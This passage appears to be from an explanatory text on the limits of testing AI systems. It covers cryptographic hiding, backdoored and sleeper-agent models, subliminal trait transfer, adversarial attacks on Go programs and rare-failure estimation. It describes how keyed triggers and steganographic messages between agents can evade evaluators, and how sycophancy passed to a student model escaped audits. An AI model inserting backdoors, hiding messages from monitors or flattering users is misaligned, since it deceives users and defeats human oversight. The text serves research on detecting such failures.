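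Suppose a predictor gives each person *x* a probability of falling ill. Write *o*\* for what really happens to that person, and *õ* for a simulated outcome, which the predictor produces by tossing a coin weighted with its own probability. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(x,o^{*})=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde{o})=1]\bigr|\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for every test } A \text{ in the class.}$$

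Dwork and her colleagues define four levels of access for a test. At the first level, the test receives only the person and an outcome. At the second, it also receives the prediction for that person. At the third, it can query the predictor about anyone, and at the fourth, it has access to the predictor's code. Srivastava compares the upper three levels to passive, adaptive and white-box evaluators.

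At the lowest level, a developer can start by giving everyone a probability of ½ and look for a test that distinguishes real outcomes from simulated ones. Such a test shows in which direction the predictions are off, so the developer can correct them. Each correction reduces the average squared error in the probabilities by at least ε². Since that error starts at ¼ or less, the developer needs at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, or 100 if ε is 0.05.

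Searching a very large class for a successful test may take a long time. But for a list of a million tests, about 14,000 fresh records are enough to estimate every test's advantage to within 0.05, with 95% confidence overall, because the number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. The developer can then certify the predictor against every test on the list, but not against tests outside it.

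Suppose a rule with a secret key determines who will fall ill, so that half of the population certainly will and the other half certainly won't. A predictor that gives everyone a probability of ½ is wrong about every individual, but it will pass every efficient test run by someone without the key. A hospital that uses it to decide how many beds to provide loses nothing, because the hospital had no efficient way to make better predictions.

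### Whose computing budget matters?

People who think that a pattern nobody can compute affects nobody can cite the hospital as an example. Any efficient process that uses the system's outputs could also serve as a test, so if the pattern made a noticeable difference to the result, the test would reveal it. On this view, a tester who can't distinguish a system from a harmless one has no reason to worry about what remains hidden.

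A regularity that no efficient test can see does no harm if the people who use or exploit the system have no more information or computing power than the tester, and meet only inputs that the tester could have drawn. But some people may have a key that reveals the regularity. Suppose an insurer relies on the system's predictions and charges everyone $500 for a policy that pays $1,000 if the customer falls ill. It breaks even on ordinary customers. A broker with the key could send it only people who are going to fall ill, and the insurer would lose $500 on each. The insurer can easily recognise the claims when they arrive, but it couldn't have sampled the broker's customers beforehand.

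With a keyed message, the tester may have the right inputs and still not recognise the harm. A system could leak a customer's data through its choice of words. The leak would do harm because the recipient could read it, even though the replies would look ordinary to everyone else. Großmann cites work by Motwani and colleagues showing that AI agents can hide their coordination by concealing messages in this way.

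Other people may have more time or computing power than the tester, like a well-equipped eavesdropper on Merkle's puzzles. Someone who stores a system's outputs today may be able to decode them in a few decades with better algorithms or a quantum computer. That matters for medical records, which can stay sensitive that long, but hardly for tomorrow's share prices. A tester who dismisses a hidden pattern as harmless is therefore making assumptions about who will have access to the system, what they know and how long its outputs will remain sensitive.

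### Do these theorems show that alignment is unsolvable?

In a November 2026 paper, Großmann uses the filtering theorems to argue more broadly against treating alignment, the goal of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, as a problem that can be solved once and for all. The paper's argument is more moderate than its title. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions, but thinks nobody can guarantee alignment in general across open-ended conditions of use.

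The theorems of Ball and colleagues support part of this. If a malicious builder may supply any model, no prompt filter with much less computing power can be guaranteed to stop every harmful request. The signature backdoor also rules out a black-box certificate that a classifier has no adversarial examples. Großmann adds results on how hard verification is. For example, deciding whether a common type of neural network has even a simple property is NP-complete, so no efficient method can do it for every such network unless P equals NP.

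A developer doesn't have to verify every possible system, and may be able to build one that is easier to check. Similarly, no program can decide for all other programs whether they will eventually stop, yet programmers regularly write programs that they can prove will stop. Großmann acknowledges that worst-case results leave room for success in restricted settings, and discusses proposals to build systems together with a formal specification, a world model and a verifier. Großmann objects that the resulting guarantee is only as good as the specification and world model. This concern is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the filtering theorems.

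Großmann also argues, correctly, that rare failures can add up when many people use a system, but this follows from the sampling rule without any cryptography.

Großmann's other two main claims are that human values do not define a single fixed target and that well-aligned systems can cause harm together. The filtering theorems have no bearing on either, because they assume a definition of harm and cover one model at a time. They fit better with Großmann's recommendation to keep monitoring the effects of AI after release. Monitors see the inputs that people really use, including any that a tester could not have created. They may also notice the consequences of some harms that no filter could recognise in the text, although somebody may already have suffered those harms by then.

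## Do trained systems contain regularities of this kind?

In the constructions so far, somebody with a secret deliberately builds the hidden behaviour into a system. Developers of neural networks usually start instead with random weights and adjust them in many small steps until the network's outputs fit a large collection of examples. There is a general argument that this kind of training should not produce a pseudorandom function by accident.

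If training finds a rule using *m* examples and a certain number of steps, an evaluator with as many examples and steps can find the rule by running the same training. The evaluator doesn't need the developer's data, because the finished system can supply the answers. Suppose the training method reliably learns any rule of some kind from *m* random examples, and the finished network gets the rule wrong on fewer than one input in 10*m*. Then *m* answers from the network will all be correct at least 90% of the time, and training on them will usually give the evaluator a working copy, so the network isn't pseudorandom to that evaluator.

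### Is testing a system easier than learning it?

An evaluator may need to know only whether the system has some property, rather than obtain a copy of it. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron compared testing for a property with learning a copy in *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation* (1998). With high probability, their tester must accept any function in a chosen class and reject any function that differs from each member of the class on more than a fraction ε of the inputs. It may accept or reject functions in between.

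Anyone who can learn a class of functions properly, meaning that the learner's conclusion always belongs to the class, can also test for that class. The tester runs the learner on the system's answers, then compares the conclusion with the system on fresh inputs. Suppose ε is 10%, so that a system far from the class differs from every function in it on at least 10% of inputs, and suppose the learner gets within 1% of any function in the class. If the system is in the class, the conclusion will disagree with it on about one of 100 fresh inputs, at most. If the system is far from the class, they will disagree on about ten or more, because the conclusion is itself in the class. A tester who accepts up to four disagreements will be wrong less than 3% of the time, apart from any failures of the learner.

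Testing can also be much easier than learning. Suppose a tester can ask the system whether a given pair of people in a large population know each other. The number of questions needed to test whether the population splits into two groups, each made up of mutual strangers, depends on ε but not on the size of the population. Learning who knows whom would take far more questions.

But the argument fails if the learner may give an answer from outside the class. Goldreich and colleagues proved that some classes are then harder to test than to learn, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P not being equal to NP. A good approximation from outside the class doesn't establish whether a member of the class would fit as well. This usually happens with neural networks, because training produces another network whatever form the rule takes. An evaluator who trains a copy can predict the original's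 outputs and may still not know whether either network has the property.

Because of the tolerance ε, a system that breaks the rule on one input in a billion passes such a test, and a copy trained on random examples would probably not reproduce the exception. So the argument that evaluators can learn what developers can learn applies to behaviour on typical inputs, not to rare triggers.

### Rules that no efficient learner can find

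If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, some small networks compute rules that no efficient training method can learn from examples. Kearns and Valiant showed this in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994) by treating an eavesdropper as a learner.

In the small RSA example from earlier, cubing 14 and dividing by 33 leaves the remainder 5. If people use this rule to encrypt messages, 14 becomes 5. An eavesdropper who knows the public rule wants to learn the decoding rule, which turns 5 back into 14. She can make as many examples as she likes by encrypting messages of her choice. The decoding rule is short, since anyone who knows the factors 3 and 11 can decode by taking a seventh power and again keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. If an efficient learner could find every rule this short from examples, she could use it to read everyone's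 messages.

Kearns and Valiant then looked for the simplest rules that are this hard to learn, and found them among logical formulas, finite-state machines and shallow threshold circuits, which are a simplified kind of neural network. A learner that did even slightly better than guessing on any of these classes could be used to break RSA. Letting the learner choose the inputs doesn't generally remove the difficulty. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Michael Kharitonov extended the result for formulas and shallow threshold circuits to learners who may ask about any input, under similar assumptions.

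So a person who knows the factors could set a network's weights by hand to compute such a rule, but efficient training on examples would not find those weights. That supports the view that accidental hiding is unlikely, but the theorems don't show which rules are hard to learn from ordinary data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes this point about a later theorem of the same kind by Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov. The hard inputs in that theorem don't resemble natural images or language, so it doesn't imply that practical networks are impossible to learn.

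### Why averages reveal so little about a parity

Some common forms of training can miss even rules that are easy to find by other means. In the 1990s, Michael Kearns introduced a model in which the learner makes statistical queries. With each query, it requests the average of some quantity over all examples and receives an answer accurate to within a tolerance τ, without seeing any individual example. Gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, uses data in roughly this way when it averages over large batches of examples before each weight update.

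Parities defeat any learner of this kind. Write the labels as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, and let χ_S be the parity of the bits in a set *S*. The learner asks for the average of a quantity φ(*x*, *y*), between −1 and 1, where *y* is the label of *x*. The answer depends on the hidden parity only through the average of *g*(*x*)χ_S(*x*), where *g*(*x*) is half the difference between φ(*x*, 1) and φ(*x*, −1). Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and it follows that

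$$\sum_S \bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(x)\chi_S(x)]\bigr)^2=\mathbb{E}[g(x)^2]\le 1.$$

At most 1/τ² parities can therefore change the answer by more than τ from what coin-toss labels would give. For all the others, the coin-toss answer is within the tolerance, so each query answered this way rules out at most 1/τ² parities. There are 2ᵈ parities on *d* bits, so a learner that has to identify the right one needs about τ²2ᵈ queries in the worst case. With 128 bits and a tolerance of one in 1,000, that is about 3 × 10³² queries.

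But a learner who sees the individual examples can easily find the parity if all the labels are correct. Each example gives one linear equation for the unknown bits, and a computer can solve the equations from little more than 128 examples in a fraction of a second. A tester who chooses the inputs can also find the parity easily. So training on averages can fail to learn a rule that an evaluator would find quickly, whereas a hidden rule must be one that training learns and the evaluator misses.

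### Where the argument runs out

What gradient descent can learn depends on how training is set up. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that if training uses one example at a time and starts from specially chosen weights, it can imitate any efficient learner, including one that solves linear equations. They also proved that if training instead averages gradients over large enough batches and the computation is slightly noisy, no network of polynomial size can learn parities efficiently, whatever its starting weights.

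The specially chosen network is in effect a hand-written program that the training steps carry out, so it is weak evidence about networks that start from random weights. An evaluator could also run whatever efficient learner the network imitates. But someone who can choose the starting weights can put a secret key in them, and what the network computes then depends on the key as well as the examples.

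Evaluators rarely have as much computing power as developers. If a developer trains a model on 100,000 processors for 90 days, an evaluator with 100 similar processors would need almost 250 years to repeat the training. Learning one regularity may take only a tiny fraction of that computation, but nobody can guarantee this in advance. The term "efficient" doesn't distinguish the two budgets, since both may be polynomial.

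The argument also assumes that the evaluator can get similar examples. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. That rule is very easy to learn from examples of both kinds. If the trigger were a long password instead of the year, the developer would still have plenty of examples, but an evaluator who didn't know the password would have none, and so would lack the right queries rather than computing power. A dishonest developer can also add a signature check after training, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' construction, so the network doesn't need to learn it.

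Finally, many AI systems can now run programs. A model that can call a pseudorandom function from a standard software library doesn't have to learn the function itself, only how to use the library. The full system could then produce keyed outputs that no efficient tester could predict. An evaluator might notice this by reading the commands that the model runs, but would not notice it from the final answers alone.

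### Can a neural network learn to predict a number generator?

Number generators let researchers measure how far ordinary training gets with a rule that looks random. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, used the linear congruential generators mentioned earlier, which follow the rule

$$x_{t+1}=(a x_t+c) \bmod m.$$

They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next number in such a sequence. In the easier task, the modulus *m* stayed the same, but the networks had to handle values of *a* and *c* that were absent from the training data. They had to predict how each sequence continued from its earlier numbers alone.

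The networks succeeded with moduli up to 2³², about 4.3 billion. For the largest modulus, training a two-layer network took just under 22 hours on four graphics processors. The count of earlier numbers needed for perfect accuracy grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus, so a modulus 16 times larger required about twice as many.

A small case shows what the networks had found. With *a* = 5, *c* = 3 and *m* = 16, a sequence that starts at 1 runs

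1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6

and then repeats. It looks irregular, but odd and even numbers alternate, and the remainders after division by 4 repeat the pattern 1, 0, 3, 2. In binary, the last digit repeats every two steps, the last two digits every four steps and the last three every eight. To predict the ninth number, we can look back eight places, find 1, and know that the answer must be 1 or 9.

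Tao and colleagues found this method in a one-layer network they had trained on the modulus 2,048. The network represented numbers by their remainders after division by 2, 4, 8 and so on, although it received each number as a separate symbol. It copied the final binary digits from an earlier number, going back the largest available power of two positions, and then used other earlier numbers to predict the remaining digits. Its accuracy therefore jumped each time the count of earlier numbers reached a new power of two. When the researchers limited the network to the single most relevant earlier number, it could still copy the final digits but could no longer predict the rest.

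In a harder task, the modulus was also new to the network. Tao and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on 32,768 different moduli between 1,024 and 65,536 and tested it on others up to 65,536. It learned to make useful predictions, though they counted 60% accuracy as success here. To see how such a network works, they examined a smaller, four-layer one trained on 128 moduli. One part of it estimated the modulus from the largest number so far in the sequence. When they replaced that part's output with the output it produced for a sequence with half the modulus, the network often predicted numbers below the smaller modulus.

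Networks with three or more layers could learn this task, while those with fewer did much worse, even when the researchers made them wider. Tao and colleagues say it is generally unclear whether such jumps in performance occur because shallow networks can't represent the method or because training can't find it. An experimenter who tried only two layers might have concluded that the sequences contained nothing a transformer could learn.

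### Harder generators and easier practice

In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) went on to study permuted congruential generators, which scramble the result before showing it. The version they studied most keeps a hidden number and updates it by the same formula as before. If the hidden number has 16 bits, the generator combines its two halves bit by bit, then rotates the resulting eight bits by an amount that depends on the hidden number's top three bits. An observer sees only the rotated bits.

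Transformers also learned these sequences, again with values of *a* and *c* that were not in their training data. With a 16-bit hidden number, a network trained on one kind of scrambling was almost always right after 128 outputs. Another network learned several kinds at once and was over 90% accurate after 512 outputs. In a separate test without scrambling, a network that saw only the top bit of each hidden number predicted that bit correctly 95% of the time by the 256th output.

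The number of outputs needed for 90% accuracy grew in proportion to the square root of the modulus:

$$L\approx\tfrac12\sqrt m.$$

This comes to 128 outputs for a modulus of 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for 2²², the largest that Tao and Barkeshli tried. The default generator in NumPy, a popular software library for numerical work, is of this type and has a modulus of 2¹²⁸. If the pattern held for a modulus that large, a transformer would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs before it could predict the next one.

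Longer sequences alone weren't enough. With a modulus of 2²⁰, a network with random starting weights was only 4% accurate after 75,000 training steps. Networks did much better when they started from the weights of one trained on a modulus of 2¹⁸, especially if the early training data included a few sequences from the smaller modulus. Tao and Barkeshli found that the networks grouped outputs by how many zeros their binary digits included and how those zeros clustered. Rotating the bits changes neither property. The same grouping works for every modulus, so a network that has learned it on a small generator can use it on a larger one.

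Tao and Barkeshli's experiments show that the limit of what this kind of learner can predict changes with sequence length, network size and the order of the training data. They don't show a neural network breaking cryptography, because none of these generators is cryptographically secure, and their designers never claimed they were. Tao and Barkeshli leave secure generators to future work.

A better method can also do much more than that limit suggests. In 2020 Charles Bouillaguet and colleagues published an attack on the generator with a modulus of 2¹²⁸ that recovers the hidden number from 64 outputs, far fewer than 9 × 10¹⁸. The attack takes up to 20,000 hours of processor time and requires the multiplier *a*, which the transformers were not given. If an evaluator trains a network on a system's outputs and the network learns nothing, the outputs may still contain a pattern that a different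 method would find.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Language models can also pick up a preference from data in which readers see no sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. An experimenter tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything else. The experimenter then trains a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the teacher's.

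Simple tests also detect little unusual in the numbers. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a small classifier used to distinguish number lists by a teacher model that favored pandas from ordinary lists. Given one list of each kind, it would pick the panda-favoring teacher's list about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

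Part of the explanation is that the teacher and student usually start out as the same model. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's at the start, and let the matrix *J* record how much each output changes when each weight changes. If Δ is small, the outputs of the two models differ by about *J*Δ. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's then changes the student's weights in the direction *JᵀJ*Δ. To see whether this direction leads towards the teacher, we take its product with Δ:

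$$\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The result is never negative, so the step moves the student towards the teacher or sideways, whatever the training inputs are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for a single small step.

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, repeated an experiment in which a teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits. A student network with the same starting weights then learns only to match some unrelated extra outputs of the teacher on images of random noise. The student ends up recognising digits much better than chance, without ever having seen one in training. The shared starting weights act a little like a key, because the extra outputs are useful only to a student that started with those weights. But this doesn't hold for every trait, since Madl found that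 preferences for particular words can pass between language models with different starting weights.

The effect is also fragile in language models. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Before training, one model named the wolf as its favourite animal about 9% of the time. After training on numbers generated by a model that favoured wolves, it did so up to 50% of the time with its standard opening instructions, but only about 13% of the time without them. The effect was weaker with too few or too many additional weights, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights.

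### Is subliminal learning computationally hidden?

Training a student on these number lists and asking for its favourite animal is an efficient test for the preference, so the lists don't hide it as a pseudorandom function hides its key. If students trained on numbers from a model that prefers wolves name wolves half the time, and students trained on neutral numbers don't, the two sets of numbers are computationally distinguishable. The same is true of any data that noticeably changes a model through efficient training.

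An evaluator still has to start from a suitable model and ask the right question. Asking only about the teacher's own trait can miss a larger change in the student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a teacher that preferred emerald raised the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

It is harder to find a trait that nobody suspects. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tried to recover the teacher's secret instructions from its number lists. They measured how well any candidate instructions *s* fit the lists by the average loss, which is low when the model with those instructions finds the teacher's replies likely. If *s*\* is the true set of instructions, the expected loss is

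$$L(s)=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[H(p_{s^*}(\cdot\mid x))\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{s^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_s(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\bigr].$$

The first term, the entropy of the teacher's replies, is the same for every candidate. The second term measures how far the candidate's predictions are from the teacher's, and it is zero only if they are identical. Hu and colleagues prove that under mild conditions only the true instructions make it zero. With enough lists and unlimited time, a tester could therefore find the true instructions by trying every possible text.

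This resembles the search for a secret key, except that a nearly correct guess helps. For the number lists, the average loss was 0.523 with no instructions and 0.410 with the true ones. Instructions that expressed a love of the right animal in other words came close, at about 0.44. But a key with one wrong bit should fit the outputs of a good pseudorandom function no better than any other wrong key.

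Hu and colleagues used this in a method called SALVE. They first replaced the instructions with a block of adjustable numbers and tuned it by gradient descent until the model predicted the lists well. Then they asked the model to repeat its instructions in words, and built up the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that fitted the lists best. SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. Seven versions of standard methods for searching through texts never did, although six of them had at least as much computing time. The seventh relied on an outside language model to suggest candidates. Most of the output from these seven was gibberish or generic instructions about numbers.

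Since equal computing budgets gave such different results, the failures came from unsuitable methods, not a shortage of computing power. But SALVE requires access to the model's internals, and Hu and colleagues found it less reliable when the experimenter had altered the teacher's internal activations instead of giving it instructions. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that a reader finds nothing in such data because students copy their teachers' individual activations, not broad meaning.

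*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find traits in the student's weights. One teacher produces data for several different tasks, and a separate student is trained on each. The trait should change every student's weights in nearly the same way, while the changes that come from learning skills should differ from task to task. In the simplest case, the method scores each direction of change by dividing the average change by its variance. If the trait contributes 1 on average with a variance of 0.01, and a skill contributes 5 with a variance of 4, the trait scores 100 and the skill 1.25. The method returns a direction even when there is no trait, so a person has to exaggerate that change in a model and see what the model writes about. Egan and colleagues recovered preferences for animals this way without specifying in advance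 what to look for.

A trait can be readable in a system's weights even when the system's outputs don't show it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes students that supply the text-reading part of an image generator, where preferences for colours did not appear in the generated images. But a method that scored 12,688 English words against the changes in a student's weights ranked the right colour first for 14 of 15 students.

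The clearest audit failures so far concern sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Madl trained a student model to match a teacher model but excluded the words that signal agreement or correction from the training target. The student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy, and four kinds of audit missed it in two families of models. Madl measured the transfer by comparing how readily the student agreed with false and true statements. This test needs very little computing power, but a tester has to suspect sycophancy to think of running it.

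## How do testers search for failures too rare to appear by chance?

Random testing finds uncommon failures slowly because knowing only that a run went well doesn't help the tester decide where to look next. But many trained systems also provide clues about where failures are likely. A weaker version of the system may fail more often in the same situations, or one harmless reply may come closer to harm than another. Testers have built several search methods around such clues, and most of these methods don't require access to the system's weights.

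### Learning from weaker versions of the system

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues used an early method of this kind to test two kinds of agent trained by reinforcement learning in simulators. One drove a car and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a human-like body and failed if it fell over. Each run started from a random track shape for the car or a random standing pose for the body.

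The quickest way to find a failure is to start from the situation where failure is most likely. Learning which situations are dangerous normally takes many examples of failure, and the finished agents failed too seldom to supply them. A typical body-controlling agent fell about once in 110,000 runs, after fewer than 300,000 training runs. Earlier versions of the same agent had fallen far more often, though, and the developer already had the records. The method uses them as follows:

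1. During training, record the starting situation of each run, how far training had progressed and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the situation and the stage of training.
3. Draw a batch of random situations and use this failure predictor to pick the one that looks most dangerous for the finished agent.
4. Run the finished agent from there, and repeat with a new batch until it fails.

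Screening a batch takes little computation because a prediction requires much less than a run. In the median case, the search found a crash after 5 runs, while random testing needed 1,000, and a fall after 33 runs, while random testing needed 110,000. Uesato and colleagues report that the search reduced the median number of runs by a factor of 198 for crashes and 3,100 for falls. Random testing would have taken 77 hours on average to find a fall. The search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

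A simpler method is to rerun the situations in which the agent failed during training. It took a median of about 10,000 runs to find a fall this way, and for one agent the method found none, because an agent can learn to handle the cases it trained on and still fail in others.

A tester who tries only the most dangerous situations no longer knows how common failures are. Importance sampling solves this by giving less weight to failures in situations that the tester has over-represented. Uesato and colleagues accept a random situation *x* with probability √*f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the predicted chance of failure, and run the agent only from accepted situations. After *T* runs, the estimated failure rate is

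$$\hat p=\frac{Z}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{C_t}{\sqrt{f(x_t)}}.$$

*C*ₜ is 1 if run *t* failed and 0 otherwise, and *Z* is the average of √*f* over random situations. If the predicted risk is 25% in one situation and 0.01% in another, the tester accepts the first situation 50% of the time and the second 1% of the time, so a failure in the second counts 50 times as much as a failure in the first. With this method, 15,000 runs were enough to estimate the rate of falls to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 runs for random testing.

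The estimate is right on average even if the predictor is poor, as long as the predictor never assigns zero risk to a dangerous situation. But if it badly underestimates the risk of some dangerous situations, most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high.

The method assumes that weaker versions fail in ways related to the final version's failures. This is plausible for a body gradually learning to balance, but false for a signature check that somebody adds after training, since the earlier versions behaved normally on signed inputs. An evaluator with only API access to the finished system also lacks the training records, although the agreement between OpenAI and four outside organisations may provide some saved earlier versions.

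### How trained opponents beat a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones to surround territory, and capture groups of stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo, published in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for ways to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program examines possible continuations before each move. When it examines 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

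Wang and colleagues could give KataGo's network any board position and see its output, but they didn't use its weights. They call this grey-box access. They trained a second network, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game against the full program, so it started against earlier, weaker versions and moved on to stronger ones once it was winning often enough.

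Training the first adversary took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network when the network played without looking ahead. It lured KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

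The researchers repeated the attack against the patched program. Training the new adversary took about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and this adversary was much harder to stop. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

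The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Apart from this trick, the adversary plays badly and loses even to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the adversary's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

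Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Training hadn't removed them either. An opponent that plays exactly as KataGo does may never try to capture a ring.

The weakness was not computationally hidden, even though ordinary play had not revealed it. Unlike someone searching for a signature trigger, the adversary could learn from each game and improve step by step, and a person who has seen the trick can repeat it. Still, the search took 2,223 days of processor time, or about six years on a single graphics processor. A tester with one processor and a week could have found the passing trick only by luck, and could not have found the ring attack by this method.

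### Attempts to make Go programs robust

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which an opponent was attacking a ring of stones. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the improved network, and it started winning again, in 47% of games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In one, KataGo went through nine rounds of training against the latest adversary, and after each round the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. In the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to find out whether KataGo's network design was to blame. The best attacks on each version did as follows:

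| Version attacked | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with practice positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more practice positions | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more practice positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

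The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot take one back because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. The adversary that found it needed 6% as much computing power as its target. The other attacks in the table all used rings that differed in size and position. To a human player, these differences are slight, and none of the variants is much harder to defend against than the rest.

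The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one newly trained adversary, using less than 5% of KataGo's training compute, won 81% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. KataGo rarely lost to the adversaries it had trained against but still lost to new ones, so a tester who replayed only the known attacks would have concluded that the problem was solved.

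The newest networks in these experiments date from May 2024. Tseng and colleagues think training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually work. The main obstacle was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences over the nine rounds.

### Measuring how rare a failure is

An adversary's win rate doesn't show how often a failure will occur in ordinary use. With language models, the tester also has to allow for chance, because the same question can get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five fairly small models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but when they asked each question 10,000 times, 74% got at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B,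 the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

An automated judge decided which replies were harmful, and such counts are reliable only if the judge is very accurate. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag about 63% of the questions even if every reply were harmless.

Asking every question 10,000 times takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, then used importance sampling to correct for the change. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The tester has to change the model's internals, so this isn't a black-box method.

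A black-box tester can save similar effort if failure is a matter of degree. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a prompt makes a model write at enormous length, which wastes computing time. The method divides this rare event into several common ones.

Suppose the tester starts with 100 random prompts and keeps the ten that produce the longest replies. The tester then makes small random changes to those ten, keeping a change only if the new reply is at least as long as the shortest of the ten original replies, until there are 100 prompts again. Each such round moves to replies that about one prompt in ten would have produced under the conditions of the round before. If the tester does this three times and 30 of the last 100 replies exceed the target length, the estimated probability is

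$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.3=0.0003.$$

This takes fewer than 400 queries, whereas 10,000 random prompts would produce only about three replies of that length. The random changes must also preserve the original distribution of prompts, or the multiplication will give the wrong answer. Eshra and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open-weight models this way, and sometimes needed only 200 queries for an estimate.

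The prompts, however, are strings of words and word fragments that a fixed formula computes from random numbers. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

The method also relies on some replies being closer to failure than others. If the tester can observe only whether a run failed, they can't tell the ten most promising prompts from the rest. Uesato and colleagues gave this as their reason for not using such methods on the car and the body. The same problem arises with a secret trigger, because a prompt one character away from the trigger gets a normal reply.

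### Forecasting the worst case from a small sample

Even if a failure doesn't appear in the sample, a tester may be able to forecast it from how close the sampled queries came to causing it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate this probability by asking the query many times, or compute it from the model's word probabilities if those are available. Most queries have a very low elicitation probability, and much of the risk usually comes from the few with the highest.

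The forecast concerns *Q*(*n*), the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. This is roughly the highest value to expect among *n* queries. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

$$\psi=-\ln\bigl(\ln\tfrac1p\bigr).$$

Statisticians have shown that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one named after Emil Gumbel. In that case, the share *S* of queries that score above ψ satisfies, for high scores,

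$$\ln S(\psi)= b-a\psi,$$

where *a* and *b* are constants. Setting *S* to 1/*n* and converting the score back into a probability gives

$$\ln\frac{1}{Q(n)}=C\,n^{-1/a},$$

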